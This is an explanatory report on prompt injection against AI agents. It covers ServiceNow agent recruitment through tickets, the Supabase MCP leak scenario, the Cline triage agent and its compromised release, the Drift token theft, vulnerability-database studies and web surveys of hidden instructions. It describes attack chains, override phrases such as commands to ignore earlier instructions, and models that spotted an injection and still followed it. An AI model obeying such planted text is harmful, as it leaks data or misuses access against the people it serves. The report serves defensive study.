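In ServiceNow, access control lists determine who may start an agent, and the identity the agent runs under determines what it may do. By default, it runs as the "dynamic user", meaning whoever started it, but it can instead run as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says that when one component calls another, the software checks the second component's access list against the identity the first one ran under.

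By these rules, the first agent in Costello's test ran as the administrator. The second agent's access check was therefore also run against the administrator, and that agent ran with the same authority. Every check passed, but none covered the person who had written the ticket. Hardy's compiler had mixed up two sources of authority inside one program, whereas here two agents in turn used the administrator's authority to carry out a stranger's request.

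ServiceNow also offers role filtering, which lets an agent inherit a role from the user who starts it only if the agent's builder has allowed that role. A second agent limited to ticket roles could not have made anyone an administrator. It could probably still have copied one ticket into another, because reading and updating tickets is its ordinary work.

To stop the copying, the application would also have to consider A, the permissions of the ticket's author, and allow only what falls within all of U, F and A. The author could not open the restricted ticket, so the agent could not have opened it either. But an administrator's agent would then lose access to most other tickets as soon as it read one from an ordinary employee, and could no longer compare a new fault with earlier ones.

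Giving an agent its own identity could strengthen or weaken security. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* recommends such an identity, called an AI user, when an agent needs more privileges than the people who start it. The agent then has those privileges even when a low-privileged user starts it, so an attacker might no longer need an administrator to do so. An AI user with few privileges would instead limit the agent much as a role filter does. Separate identities also make agents' actions easier to trace. Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, gives its agents unique identities and activity logs that customers can audit.

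Costello recommended separating the agents into teams by task and requiring approval for powerful tools. Separate teams would have stopped the first agent from calling the second, but the administrator would have had to start the second agent by hand for legitimate work. With approval, which ServiceNow calls supervised mode, the administrator would have seen a request to overwrite a ticket during what should have been a routine summary. However, the agents could not have finished work that needed those tools overnight unless someone was there to approve it.

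### When the attacker can give the approval

Costello found another flaw in October 2025 that showed a limit of approval steps. ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for connections from outside agents, and the software accepted an email address as proof of identity. According to AppOmni, an outsider who had the secret could act as any user, including an administrator, and run that user's agents.

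This demonstration again used the agent that managed records. Its tool for creating records ran in supervised mode, so it asked for confirmation before creating an account and again before granting the administrator role. Costello confirmed both times in the administrator's name. The approval step worked as intended, but the software had misidentified the person approving.

ServiceNow fixed this flaw within a week of the report by replacing the shared credentials and removing the record-management agent from the product. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that the company had no evidence of attacks before the fix. The agent carried out requests that appeared to come from its rightful user, so exploiting the flaw did not require a model to mistake data for an instruction.

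### A support message read with full database access

Supabase hosts databases for software developers. Its MCP server lets a model query those databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In mid-2025 a team called General Analysis described how this setup could expose a company's private data. Willison (2025) notes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the team constructed the scenario and did not report a breach at a real customer.

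In the scenario, one database holds both customers' support messages and private records. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent connects with an account that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. One customer's message contains instructions, and the agent follows them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) outlines the same scenario, in which the agent reads private data and writes it into a text field the attacker can see.

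As with the Gemini calendar event, the data leaves through an ordinary shared record. The trust decision was to let an agent read messages from the public through an account that could also read every private table and write to the tickets. A developer might well overlook this because the request was only for a list of tickets.

Read-only access would have kept the agent from writing the private data into the ticket, but the developer could not then have used the agent to correct a record or change a table. The agent could still have read the data into its context window, and another of the editor's tools might have sent it out. An account subject to the row-level rules would have kept the agent from reading the private tables, but developers often need to look across many customers' rows to find the cause of a fault.

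If each query had needed approval, a developer who read carefully would have noticed a request to read an unrelated private table. A participant in an online discussion, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), proposed a design that relies less on the developer's attention. One model context would read the tickets and another would query the database, with ordinary code between them to enforce rules. The participant acknowledged that Cursor had only one context, so its users could not adopt this design.

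Supabase planned at the time to offer tokens that would let customers choose which services a model could reach, and whether it could write to them or only read. The company was also building a detector for injected text, though it conceded that detectors are imperfect, and adding warnings to its documentation. Of these measures, only the tokens would limit what an agent can do after it has followed instructions in a hostile message.

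### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, a public registry that developers install software from. Two people directly involved wrote detailed accounts. Rizwan (2026) wrote *Post-mortem* for the company, and the security researcher Adnan Khan, who publishes as adnanthekhan, described the underlying weakness in *Clinejection*.

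On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an agent that used Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues, or problem reports, that people filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job. The application placed the issue's title directly in Claude's instructions, whereas Anthropic recommends keeping outside text in tool results. When Khan tried an attack on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many attempts he made.

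The maintainers had limited the agent's GitHub permissions so that it could read the project's code but write only to issues. However, the agent's issue-sorting job shared a cache (a store of files saved for reuse) with the job that published a new test version each night. Anyone who could run commands in the sorting job could plant files in the cache that the publishing job would later load. The publishing job held the credentials for releasing Cline's software.

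According to Khan, the registries for editor extensions tied credentials to the publisher rather than to a particular extension, and Cline used the same npm package for test and ordinary releases. An attacker who stole a credential from the nightly job could therefore publish to all users. Several trust decisions connected an issue title to a release, and only one of them was in the agent's settings.

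Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, although the registry's management page showed no active tokens. The next day Khan received an anonymous email whose author claimed to hold valid Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

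On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. Its only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident affected people who installed the command-line program in that period, but not users of Cline's editor extensions. Cline compared the package with its predecessor and found no malicious code, so the harm was small compared with what someone could have done with the same token.

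The thief probably got in through the issue-sorting agent. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes more firmly that an attacker found Khan's public test before he announced it and used the same weakness to steal the credentials, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The case is therefore good evidence that the design was dangerous and that somebody stole a token, but weaker evidence that they did it by misleading the model.

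Without shell access, the agent could not have run an attacker's program. It could still have read the code, labelled issues and posted replies, but not run Cline to check whether a reported fault was real. If test versions had used a separate package and credential, as Khan recommended, a credential stolen from the nightly job could not have been used to attack ordinary users. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run would have prevented strangers from triggering the agent on their own, but the maintainers had added the agent to avoid doing that initial review themselves.

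Cline told Khan that its release process required a maintainer to approve production releases. However, anyone who held the npm token could publish to the registry without going through that process.

Cline removed the agent and promised that future automation would have read-only access and no shell. It stopped using caches in jobs that handle release credentials and replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job and version of the code. Rizwan writes that giving such an agent a shell is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and he does not blame the model.

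### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes sales software. Businesses use Drift to talk with potential customers and, according to The Record, usually connect it to other systems to keep track of these contacts. Many connect it to Salesforce, which stores their customer records. To do this, a business grants Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets Drift use Salesforce on the business's behalf.

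The intrusion began between March and June 2025, when an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that the attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop notes that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. The published findings do not describe the attacker deceiving a model.

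From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker took records of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

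Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, was one of the victims. The attacker copied the text of its support cases between 12 and 17 August, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own access tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. An agent that can read every support ticket is more dangerous than it looks, because tickets can contain credentials.

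The losses depended partly on what each customer had connected, because a token can't open a system that its owner never granted access to. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce and therefore considered the risk to its customers' data much lower. Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce system was unaffected but the attacker might have reached one mailbox through Drift's email connection. These are the companies' own findings, and other differences between them may have mattered.

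A narrower token might have let Drift look up and create sales contacts without reading old support cases, but then the chat agent could not have mentioned a customer's earlier complaint. An approval step inside Drift would not have stopped the attacker, who used the tokens directly without going through Drift. An effective limit would have had to apply in Salesforce, such as a cap on how many records one connection can export.

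Drift already had a separate identity in customers' systems. This did not prevent the theft, but it helped afterwards. Larsen and colleagues told customers to check their Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection user. Salesforce and Salesloft could revoke Drift's tokens without closing any employee's account.

SecurityWeek reports Salesloft's position that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. This is fair if it means nobody exploited a fault in the chat product. But Drift's design put the tokens of hundreds of customers in one environment, and many of these tokens gave access to far more than a chat about prices required. Salesloft later described measures such as frequently replacing application secrets, implicitly acknowledging that stored credentials are a risk even when the product using them works correctly.

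The attacks described for ServiceNow, Supabase and Cline would have failed if the models had ignored the hostile text. A perfect model would not have protected Drift's customers, and the Drift incident appears to have caused the most actual harm of the four. Improvements in how models follow instructions would therefore not prevent a large and well-documented kind of loss.

### The dispute over "works as designed"

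After Costello reported that agents could be recruited through tickets, ServiceNow told him that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. CyberScoop reports that the company confirmed these were deliberate design choices. Costello agrees, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "It isn't a bug in the AI", and he found the discovery alarming for that reason. He and ServiceNow disagree about whether an intended feature with these defaults is also a security flaw.

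ServiceNow has a reasonable case. Customers buy cooperating agents so that they don't have to plan every combination of tasks in advance, and an agent that acts with its user's permissions is easy to understand. Administrators could turn discovery off for particular agents, split up the teams or require approval. Tight restrictions also cause failures. ServiceNow warns that a workflow won't run if its user lacks access to any component attached to it, even one the task doesn't need. Customers may respond by granting everyone broader access.

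But this defence holds only if customers made the choice. According to AppOmni, the software often grouped agents into teams without users realising it, and even most administrators did not know that the component that recruits agents existed. An administrator who asks for a summary of one ticket has not knowingly decided that the ticket's author may direct an agent with access to all the other tickets. ServiceNow made that decision when it chose the defaults. Better documentation gives administrators a chance to reverse the decision only if they read it and recognise their own set-up in it.

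ServiceNow's defaults only partly explain the results of Costello's test. He writes that such attacks succeed only when tools run without approval, and the setting that forces tools to run this way, whatever their individual settings, was off by default. When he examined the impersonation flaw, at least one of the record-management agent's tools was in supervised mode. A customer who kept approval on for every powerful tool would have had a real safeguard, as ServiceNow can fairly point out.

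ServiceNow treated the impersonation flaw differently, patching it and listing it in the public vulnerability catalogue. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* places it in the class "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That description would also fit the ticket test, in which an agent used an administrator's access for a task that needed only one ticket. But in the ticket test the software passed on a true identity, as its designers had planned, whereas the impersonation flaw let it accept a false one, which no customer could want.

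ServiceNow has since changed a default so that new installations of its later software deny access to agents unless an administrator explicitly allows it. Existing customers who upgrade must opt in to this setting. It would not have stopped Costello's ticket, because the administrator was entitled to start both agents. Role filtering limits a running agent's permissions more directly, but its value depends on how narrowly the builder sets the list of roles.

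Costello's employer, AppOmni, also had a commercial interest in the problem. On 19 November 2025 it announced a product to monitor and block attacks on ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025), and his report recommends it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists his finding as risk research, not as an incident. The index also found no published third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents, so customers had little independent evidence for judging the defaults.

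Some customers accept part of the responsibility. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare apologised to its customers and wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". A company can choose its suppliers and refuse a connection it doesn't need, but it cannot easily judge a default it doesn't know about. In ServiceNow's case, only the vendor could change that default for every customer at once.

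## What vulnerability records and observed attacks show

Case reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Public vulnerability databases cover many more products and list reported flaws, including many with no known victims. Researchers have also searched the web for text written to influence language models. These searches find real attempts but seldom show whether the attempts succeeded.

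### Familiar mistakes in LLM packages

GitHub keeps a public database of security advisories. Each advisory names a software package, the affected versions and the severity of the flaw, and usually gives one or more entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of the mistakes that make software insecure. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories on 133 packages.

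The researchers read each package's documentation and judged that the keywords had matched 33 packages, with 35 advisories, that were unrelated to language models. Another 84 packages, with 226 advisories, exist to run or coordinate LLMs. The remaining 16, with 34 advisories, are general tools that LLM applications often use, such as databases for retrieval.

Code injection was the most common weakness, appearing in 24 advisories. Command injection and unsafe deserialization appeared in 22 each, and another 19 advisories had a narrower label for operating system command injection. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, and it is unsafe if the data can make the program run code. Programmers were making all of these mistakes long before language models. The totals include the 35 unrelated advisories, but injection and deserialization were also the most common weaknesses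 in a random sample of 100 that the researchers drew from the other 260.

Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a weakness class specific to LLM software. However, advisory labels are a weak test of this, because whoever files an advisory has to choose from an existing list. Suppose a model follows a stranger's instruction and writes a harmful command, which the application then runs. "Command injection" would be a correct label, but readers wouldn't learn from it that a model was involved. The labels do show that the code needing repair usually contained a mistake that security engineers already know how to find.

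Two of the researchers then labelled the sample of 100 by hand, using a list of ten risks in LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. They first worked independently, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and then settled their differences. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 did.

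| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The supply-chain label covers compromised models, data, tools and dependencies. It is the most common label partly because the data come from GitHub's advisories, which concern packages that other people build on. Nine of the advisories with this label involved operating-system command injection, and six involved a sensitive function with no login check. A company that installs one of these packages has a supply-chain problem, but a faulty package unrelated to LLMs would cause the same problem.

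The sample's size also makes the share for prompt injection uncertain. If 18 of 100 sampled advisories have the label, the share among all 260 could plausibly be from about 12% to 24%.

Prompt injection usually appeared with another fault. Of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection, ten were also labelled as improper output handling, ten as excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission), and seven as both. About 13 therefore involved a further fault in how the application handled the model's output or what it let the model do. In one advisory, an outsider's text influenced the input a model gave to a tool, and the software passed that input to an interface that executes commands.

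This overlap supports the view that the danger of an injection depends on what the model's output can reach. But the way people report flaws exaggerates the overlap. Few people will file a security advisory if a model follows injected instructions and only produces a silly answer, so the database contains mainly injections that reached something valuable.

### Flaws that need a model and flaws that do not

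GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved in the attack. Shifat and colleagues illustrate this gap with spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to a text-processing library. According to its advisory, an attacker could run code through a prompt template, which is a prompt with blanks for the software to fill in. The software fills in the template before the model receives it, so an attacker who controls the template can run code regardless of the model's output. The researchers nonetheless treat this as a risk that arises through prompts and model output.

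A clearer test is whether the attack would still work without the model's output. An older version of LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many companies' models, let users choose the address to which the server sent a request, and the request included the operator's OpenAI key. A user could enter the address of their own server and collect the key. LiteLLM was a confused deputy here, but the attack didn't need any output from a model.

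In 2026 researchers applied this test to published vulnerabilities. They started from 2,888 records on 230 components of LLM software and kept 116 flaws that they could reproduce and that had a working fix. An attacker could exploit 75 of these flaws without a model's output, and only the other 41 required it.

Selection removed most of the original records, so 41 out of 116 is not a reliable estimate for LLM software in general. It does show that a database search for LLM products returns many flaws that a better model would not have prevented. Counting every result as a language model failure would greatly overstate the model's role.

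The researchers sorted the 41 flaws by sink:

| Sink | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 20 | LangChain's component for arithmetic ran Python code that the model had written |
| Database query | 7 | LlamaIndex ran model-written queries that could create files on the server |
| Agent action | 7 | A document-conversion tool, mcp-markdownify-server, would open any file on its machine if a hostile prompt led the model to request it |
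| Display | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT displayed web-page code from the model without removing scripts |
| Parsing of the output | 3 | vLLM, a program for running models, could execute code while reading a tool call written by the model |

In the LangChain example, the builders wanted a model to answer arithmetic questions reliably, so they had it write a short program and then ran it. This works well for arithmetic, but the component did not restrict what the program could do, so a question that led the model to write different code gave the questioner control of the machine. The questioner may be the application's legitimate user. In that case, training the model to distrust retrieved documents would not help, because the request comes from someone the model is supposed to obey.

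Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) were rated critical. This is not surprising, because nearly half of the flaws involve code execution, which usually gets a high rating. A severity score mainly describes how much an attacker could do with a flaw and how easy it is to reach. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed or how often a particular model would write the harmful output.

### How developers repaired the flaws

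LlamaIndex connects models to data, and one of its components let a model write queries for SQLite, a small database program. A hostile query could create a file by using the command that attaches a second database. The developers fixed this flaw at the sink by using SQLite's own permission check to refuse the command, even though the model can still write it.

The researchers also asked coding agents to repair the same flaws. For LlamaIndex, one agent's fix searched the model's query for forbidden words. This blocked the attack but also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". For ChuanhuChatGPT, an agent neutralized web-page code only in the part of the program that handled ordinary messages. A message that arrived already formatted took another route and still reached the browser with its script intact. The human developers had restored the cleaning step at the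 point of display, which every message must pass through.

Both failed repairs treated the model's text as the problem and relied on recognising bad versions of it. Across 20 combinations of coding agent and model, the agents repaired on average 25.8% of the flaws that need a model, about 11 percentage points below their rate for other flaws. In many failures, the repaired program kept its features but remained open to some form of the attack. In others, the agent stopped the attack by breaking a feature that users needed. The developers' own repairs were larger for flaws that need a model, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the others.

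These repairs are good evidence that builders can often remove the danger without changing the model. They do not show that builders always can, because the researchers included a flaw only if a code change blocked the attack and left normal functions working. This rule excluded any flaw that only a better-trained model could fix. The tests also replayed harmful model output that the researchers had prepared, instead of running a live model, so they measured whether the code was safe once the model had been misled, not how easily someone could mislead it.

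### What vulnerability databases leave out

GitHub's database covers packages that people download and install. ChatGPT and Gemini are hosted products, so their vendors can fix them without asking customers to update anything. This makes a public warning less urgent, and there may be no version number to put in it. Microsoft published an identifier for EchoLeak even though its customers had nothing to install. Outsiders can't tell how many similar flaws other vendors have fixed without publishing an identifier.

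Vendors also influence what counts as a flaw. A count of vulnerability identifiers would include ServiceNow's impersonation flaw but not Costello's ticket attack, which ServiceNow classed as intended behaviour. Both let a person with few rights use an administrator's access.

Applications that a company builds for itself are even less likely to appear in vulnerability databases. If the kettle shop's agent emails a customer's record to a stranger, the shop has no reason to file an advisory, because nobody else runs that agent. There may also be no faulty component, so databases organised by package undercount failures caused by combining sound components.

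A successful injection doesn't usually get its own vulnerability identifier. Identifiers are assigned to flaws in products, so a thousand hostile emails that exploit the same flaw would add at most one record. The number of records therefore can't be used to estimate the number of attacks, and a recorded flaw may never have harmed anyone.

As with case reports, attention affects how many flaws are recorded. Many of the 230 components came from Huntr, a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI software, so a project with 20 records may simply have more people looking for flaws in it. Shifat and colleagues add that their keywords could miss relevant advisories and that their data contain only disclosed flaws.

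Some of these biases hide faults in applications, and others hide failures of the model. A company can retrain a model to resist a known attack without publishing a record, and nobody would write a package advisory for a model that is merely easy to mislead. The databases are therefore a poor basis for dividing blame by percentage. They are more useful for showing where damage occurs once a model is involved, and on that point the 41 flaws match the case reports. In each type, ordinary software accepted the model's output and used it in a way the builders had not restricted.

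### Searching the public web for injections

Attempts on the public web are easier to count because anyone can read the pages. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages. The researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether the suspicious text was part of the page's normal content, and people checked the results.

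Most of the initial matches were harmless quotations from research papers, blog posts and security articles explaining injections. A scanner that matches phrases without accounting for context would count these quotations as attacks.

Many of the real examples were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI system to change its tone. Some website owners asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others asked them to recommend the owner's business over competitors. Some told AI systems to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several that would delete files from the user's machine if an agent followed the instructions. It judged both kinds unsophisticated and did not find significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

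Google reports a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase is hard to interpret. It could be a rise from 25 to 33 pages or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the numbers are small, a few website owners could account for the whole change.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing counts for an earlier month. The researchers examined about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After checking these in groups and individually, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

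That is about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. The host figure is often more informative because one owner can add the same text to every page of a site. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched for the phrases directly, so these results add examples but can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

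### Who writes them and why

In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. Injections that outsiders planted on somebody else's website were therefore rare in this sample, although people often imagine the attack that way.

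The researchers also inferred the purpose of each injection. The table covers all 15,387 from the three sources, and some have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
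| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

The most common template is an instruction for an AI reader to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class such disruption as offensive, but much of it probably comes from website owners who don't want automated programs to copy their pages. For a user whose assistant produces nonsense, the text is an injection whatever the owner's motive.

Of more than 15,000 injections, only 13 tried to extract secrets, and another 157 contained commands meant to damage a system, such as one to delete database tables. The researchers judged from the wording that both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents. These agents often have access to customer data and internal systems, so even a rare attempt could do serious harm if it worked.

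Both searches would miss a careful attacker because they began with known phrases, most of which openly address an AI system or tell it to disregard its instructions. The EchoLeak email, for example, did neither. The attempts found on the web were therefore crude partly because the searches looked for crude attempts. Khodayari and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound and note that a website could also hide hostile text from an archive like Common Crawl by showing it only to AI visitors.

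54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who also saw templates repeated across websites and took this as a sign of "organized tooling". But Khodayari and colleagues write that their data do not show coordination. Website owners often copy code from one another, and they could copy instructions to AI visitors just as easily.

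The texts also tend to stay in place. The Internet Archive had copies from a year earlier for most of the affected pages, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted in October 2025 were therefore at least a year old.

### Places where an author has more to gain

The writer of a random web page has little to gain from misleading a model, but people have more reason to do so when somebody will use the model's answer to make a decision. For example, a job applicant who expects software to rank candidates has an obvious motive. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs. If that figure is right, injections are more than a thousand times as common in CVs as on the pages in Common Crawl, though the exact ratio means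 little because the two studies used different methods.

The web search could hardly have found this. Khodayari and colleagues identified only 48 injections that promoted a job candidate, because most people send their CVs to employers without publishing them. Support tickets, emails and calendar invitations, which carried the attacks on Copilot, ServiceNow and Gemini, are also rarely published. The most serious problems in the case reports involved texts like these, which are harder to search than public web pages.

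Attackers may also want to get an advertisement approved. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" that the group reported in December 2025. In hidden text, the page's author claimed that the advertisement had already passed a compliance check and told the reviewing system to approve it. The author evidently expected an AI system to decide whether the advertisement could run.

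The trust decision in such a review system would be to let the text under review influence the verdict on it. This is partly unavoidable because the reviewer must read the advertisement. But the system could take the record of earlier checks from its own database, which advertisers can't write to, and ignore anything the page says about them.

Unit 42 presents the page as evidence that attackers have begun to use injection in earnest, but says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer. It rates severity by the attacker's apparent intent, because defenders can seldom see which techniques succeed. An injection that appears meant to be destructive can therefore be rated "critical" even if it never affected anyone.

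### From attempts to effects

To begin testing whether attempted injections have any effect, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections at random and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. The models included members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT families. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, the page's source code, the full response from the web server, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

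The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of their runs and models from closed-source vendors in 0.6%. The form of the page also mattered:

| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Browser snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

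A web page's source code and snapshots preserve signs that a sentence was hidden or separate from the main text. Converting the page to plain text removes these signs, so the hidden sentence reaches the model as part of the article. A developer might choose plain text because it is shorter and cheaper to process, without thinking of this as a security decision.

Errors account for part of the difference, because source code and server responses were often too long for the smaller models to read. But excluding the failed runs raises the rate for source code only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text. These results suggest that the choice of model and the way the application prepares a page both substantially affect the rate.

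An application could also discard text that human visitors cannot see. About 87% of the injections in the collection were invisible, either because browsers never display that part of a page or because whoever wrote the text had hidden it, for instance by matching its colour to the background. Removing hidden text would not require the model to recognise an attack, but it would not stop visible injections, and an attacker who knew about the filter could make the text visible.

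The closed-source models pointed out the suspicious text in about a quarter of their runs. But in six runs across the whole test, a model identified the injection and still followed it, for example by warning the reader about the page while also switching to German as instructed.

All of these runs ended with a summary, and none of the models could send an email or change a record, so the experiment measured influence on answers rather than harm. An agent with tools might do worse, because an early mistake can affect its later actions, or better, because its builders may have restricted those actions. The sample gave each distinct injection an equal chance of selection, so the 1.6% rate isn't weighted by how often each one appears on the web.

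With those reservations, if about 8 pages in a million contain an injection and a model follows 1.6% of them, roughly one page summary in 8 million would be affected, most likely by a prank or a protest against scraping. An assistant that summarised a million random pages a day would be misled about once a week. An attacker who sends a ticket to the kettle shop does not depend on this average, because the shop's agent reads every ticket.

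## Can instructions and data be separated in one stream of text?

Hidden sentences on web pages can influence a model because it reads the page and the developer's instructions as one sequence of tokens. Engineers have already faced similar problems in telephone networks, databases and computer memory, where outsiders got a machine to treat their data as a command. In each case, they changed the machine so that it kept data and commands apart. Researchers disagree about whether engineers can do the same for language models, and whether that would be enough.

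### How older systems did it

In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, traces this to the network's design, which sent control signals along the same path as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of this fixed the general problem. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed it by moving control commands to a separate channel, so the switch no longer took commands from the voice channel.

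Databases had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query them. Suppose the kettle shop's console looks up customers by name, and its code builds each query by pasting the name between single quotation marks. The name O'Brien breaks the query, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and reads the rest of the name as SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker does this on purpose and adds SQL that, for example, makes the query return every customer.

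With a parameterised query, the developer writes the command first and leaves a placeholder for the name:

`SELECT address FROM customers WHERE name = $1`

The *Overview* in PostgreSQL's documentation describes three steps. In the parse step, the database analyses the command and stores the result without the customer's name. The program supplies the name in the bind step, and the database runs the query in the execute step. Because the database has already parsed the SQL when it receives "O'Brien", it looks for a customer with exactly that name, including the apostrophe. If an attacker enters SQL instead of a name, the database looks for a customer whose name is that text and finds nobody.

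Programmers can get this separation from existing functions such as PHP's *pg_query_params*, which passes the values separately from the command text. PostgreSQL also starts each message with one byte for its type and four bytes for its length. The database finds the end of the message by counting bytes, so nothing in the contents, such as a punctuation mark in a name, can end the message early.

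Parameterised queries have two limits. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a placeholder can't stand for the name of a table or column, so those names should come from the program's own code or a fixed list. A person can also supply a valid value they have no right to use, such as another customer's number, and the database will run the intended query and return that customer's record. OWASP therefore also recommends least privilege for database accounts.

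Computer memory holds both instructions and data. In a buffer overflow attack, an outsider sends more input than the program has room for, and the processor runs part of that input as instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the usual defense: the operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Input goes into writable memory, so the processor will not run it.

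Attackers found a way around this rule too. In return-oriented programming, they add only data, but the data makes the processor run pieces of the program's existing instructions in an order the attackers choose. The rule is still useful because it stops the simplest attacks.

### The argument from the next token

David C, in his December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix will work. A database executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, so engineers could enforce a distinction that already existed. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate has hidden a line in one telling the model to approve the application. The model predicts each token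 from everything so far, including the recruiter's criteria and the hidden line, and has no step that finishes parsing the instructions before the CV arrives.

Developers can mark which text is data, run a detector over the input, or train a model to give instructions priority. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where developers can't accept the remaining risk.

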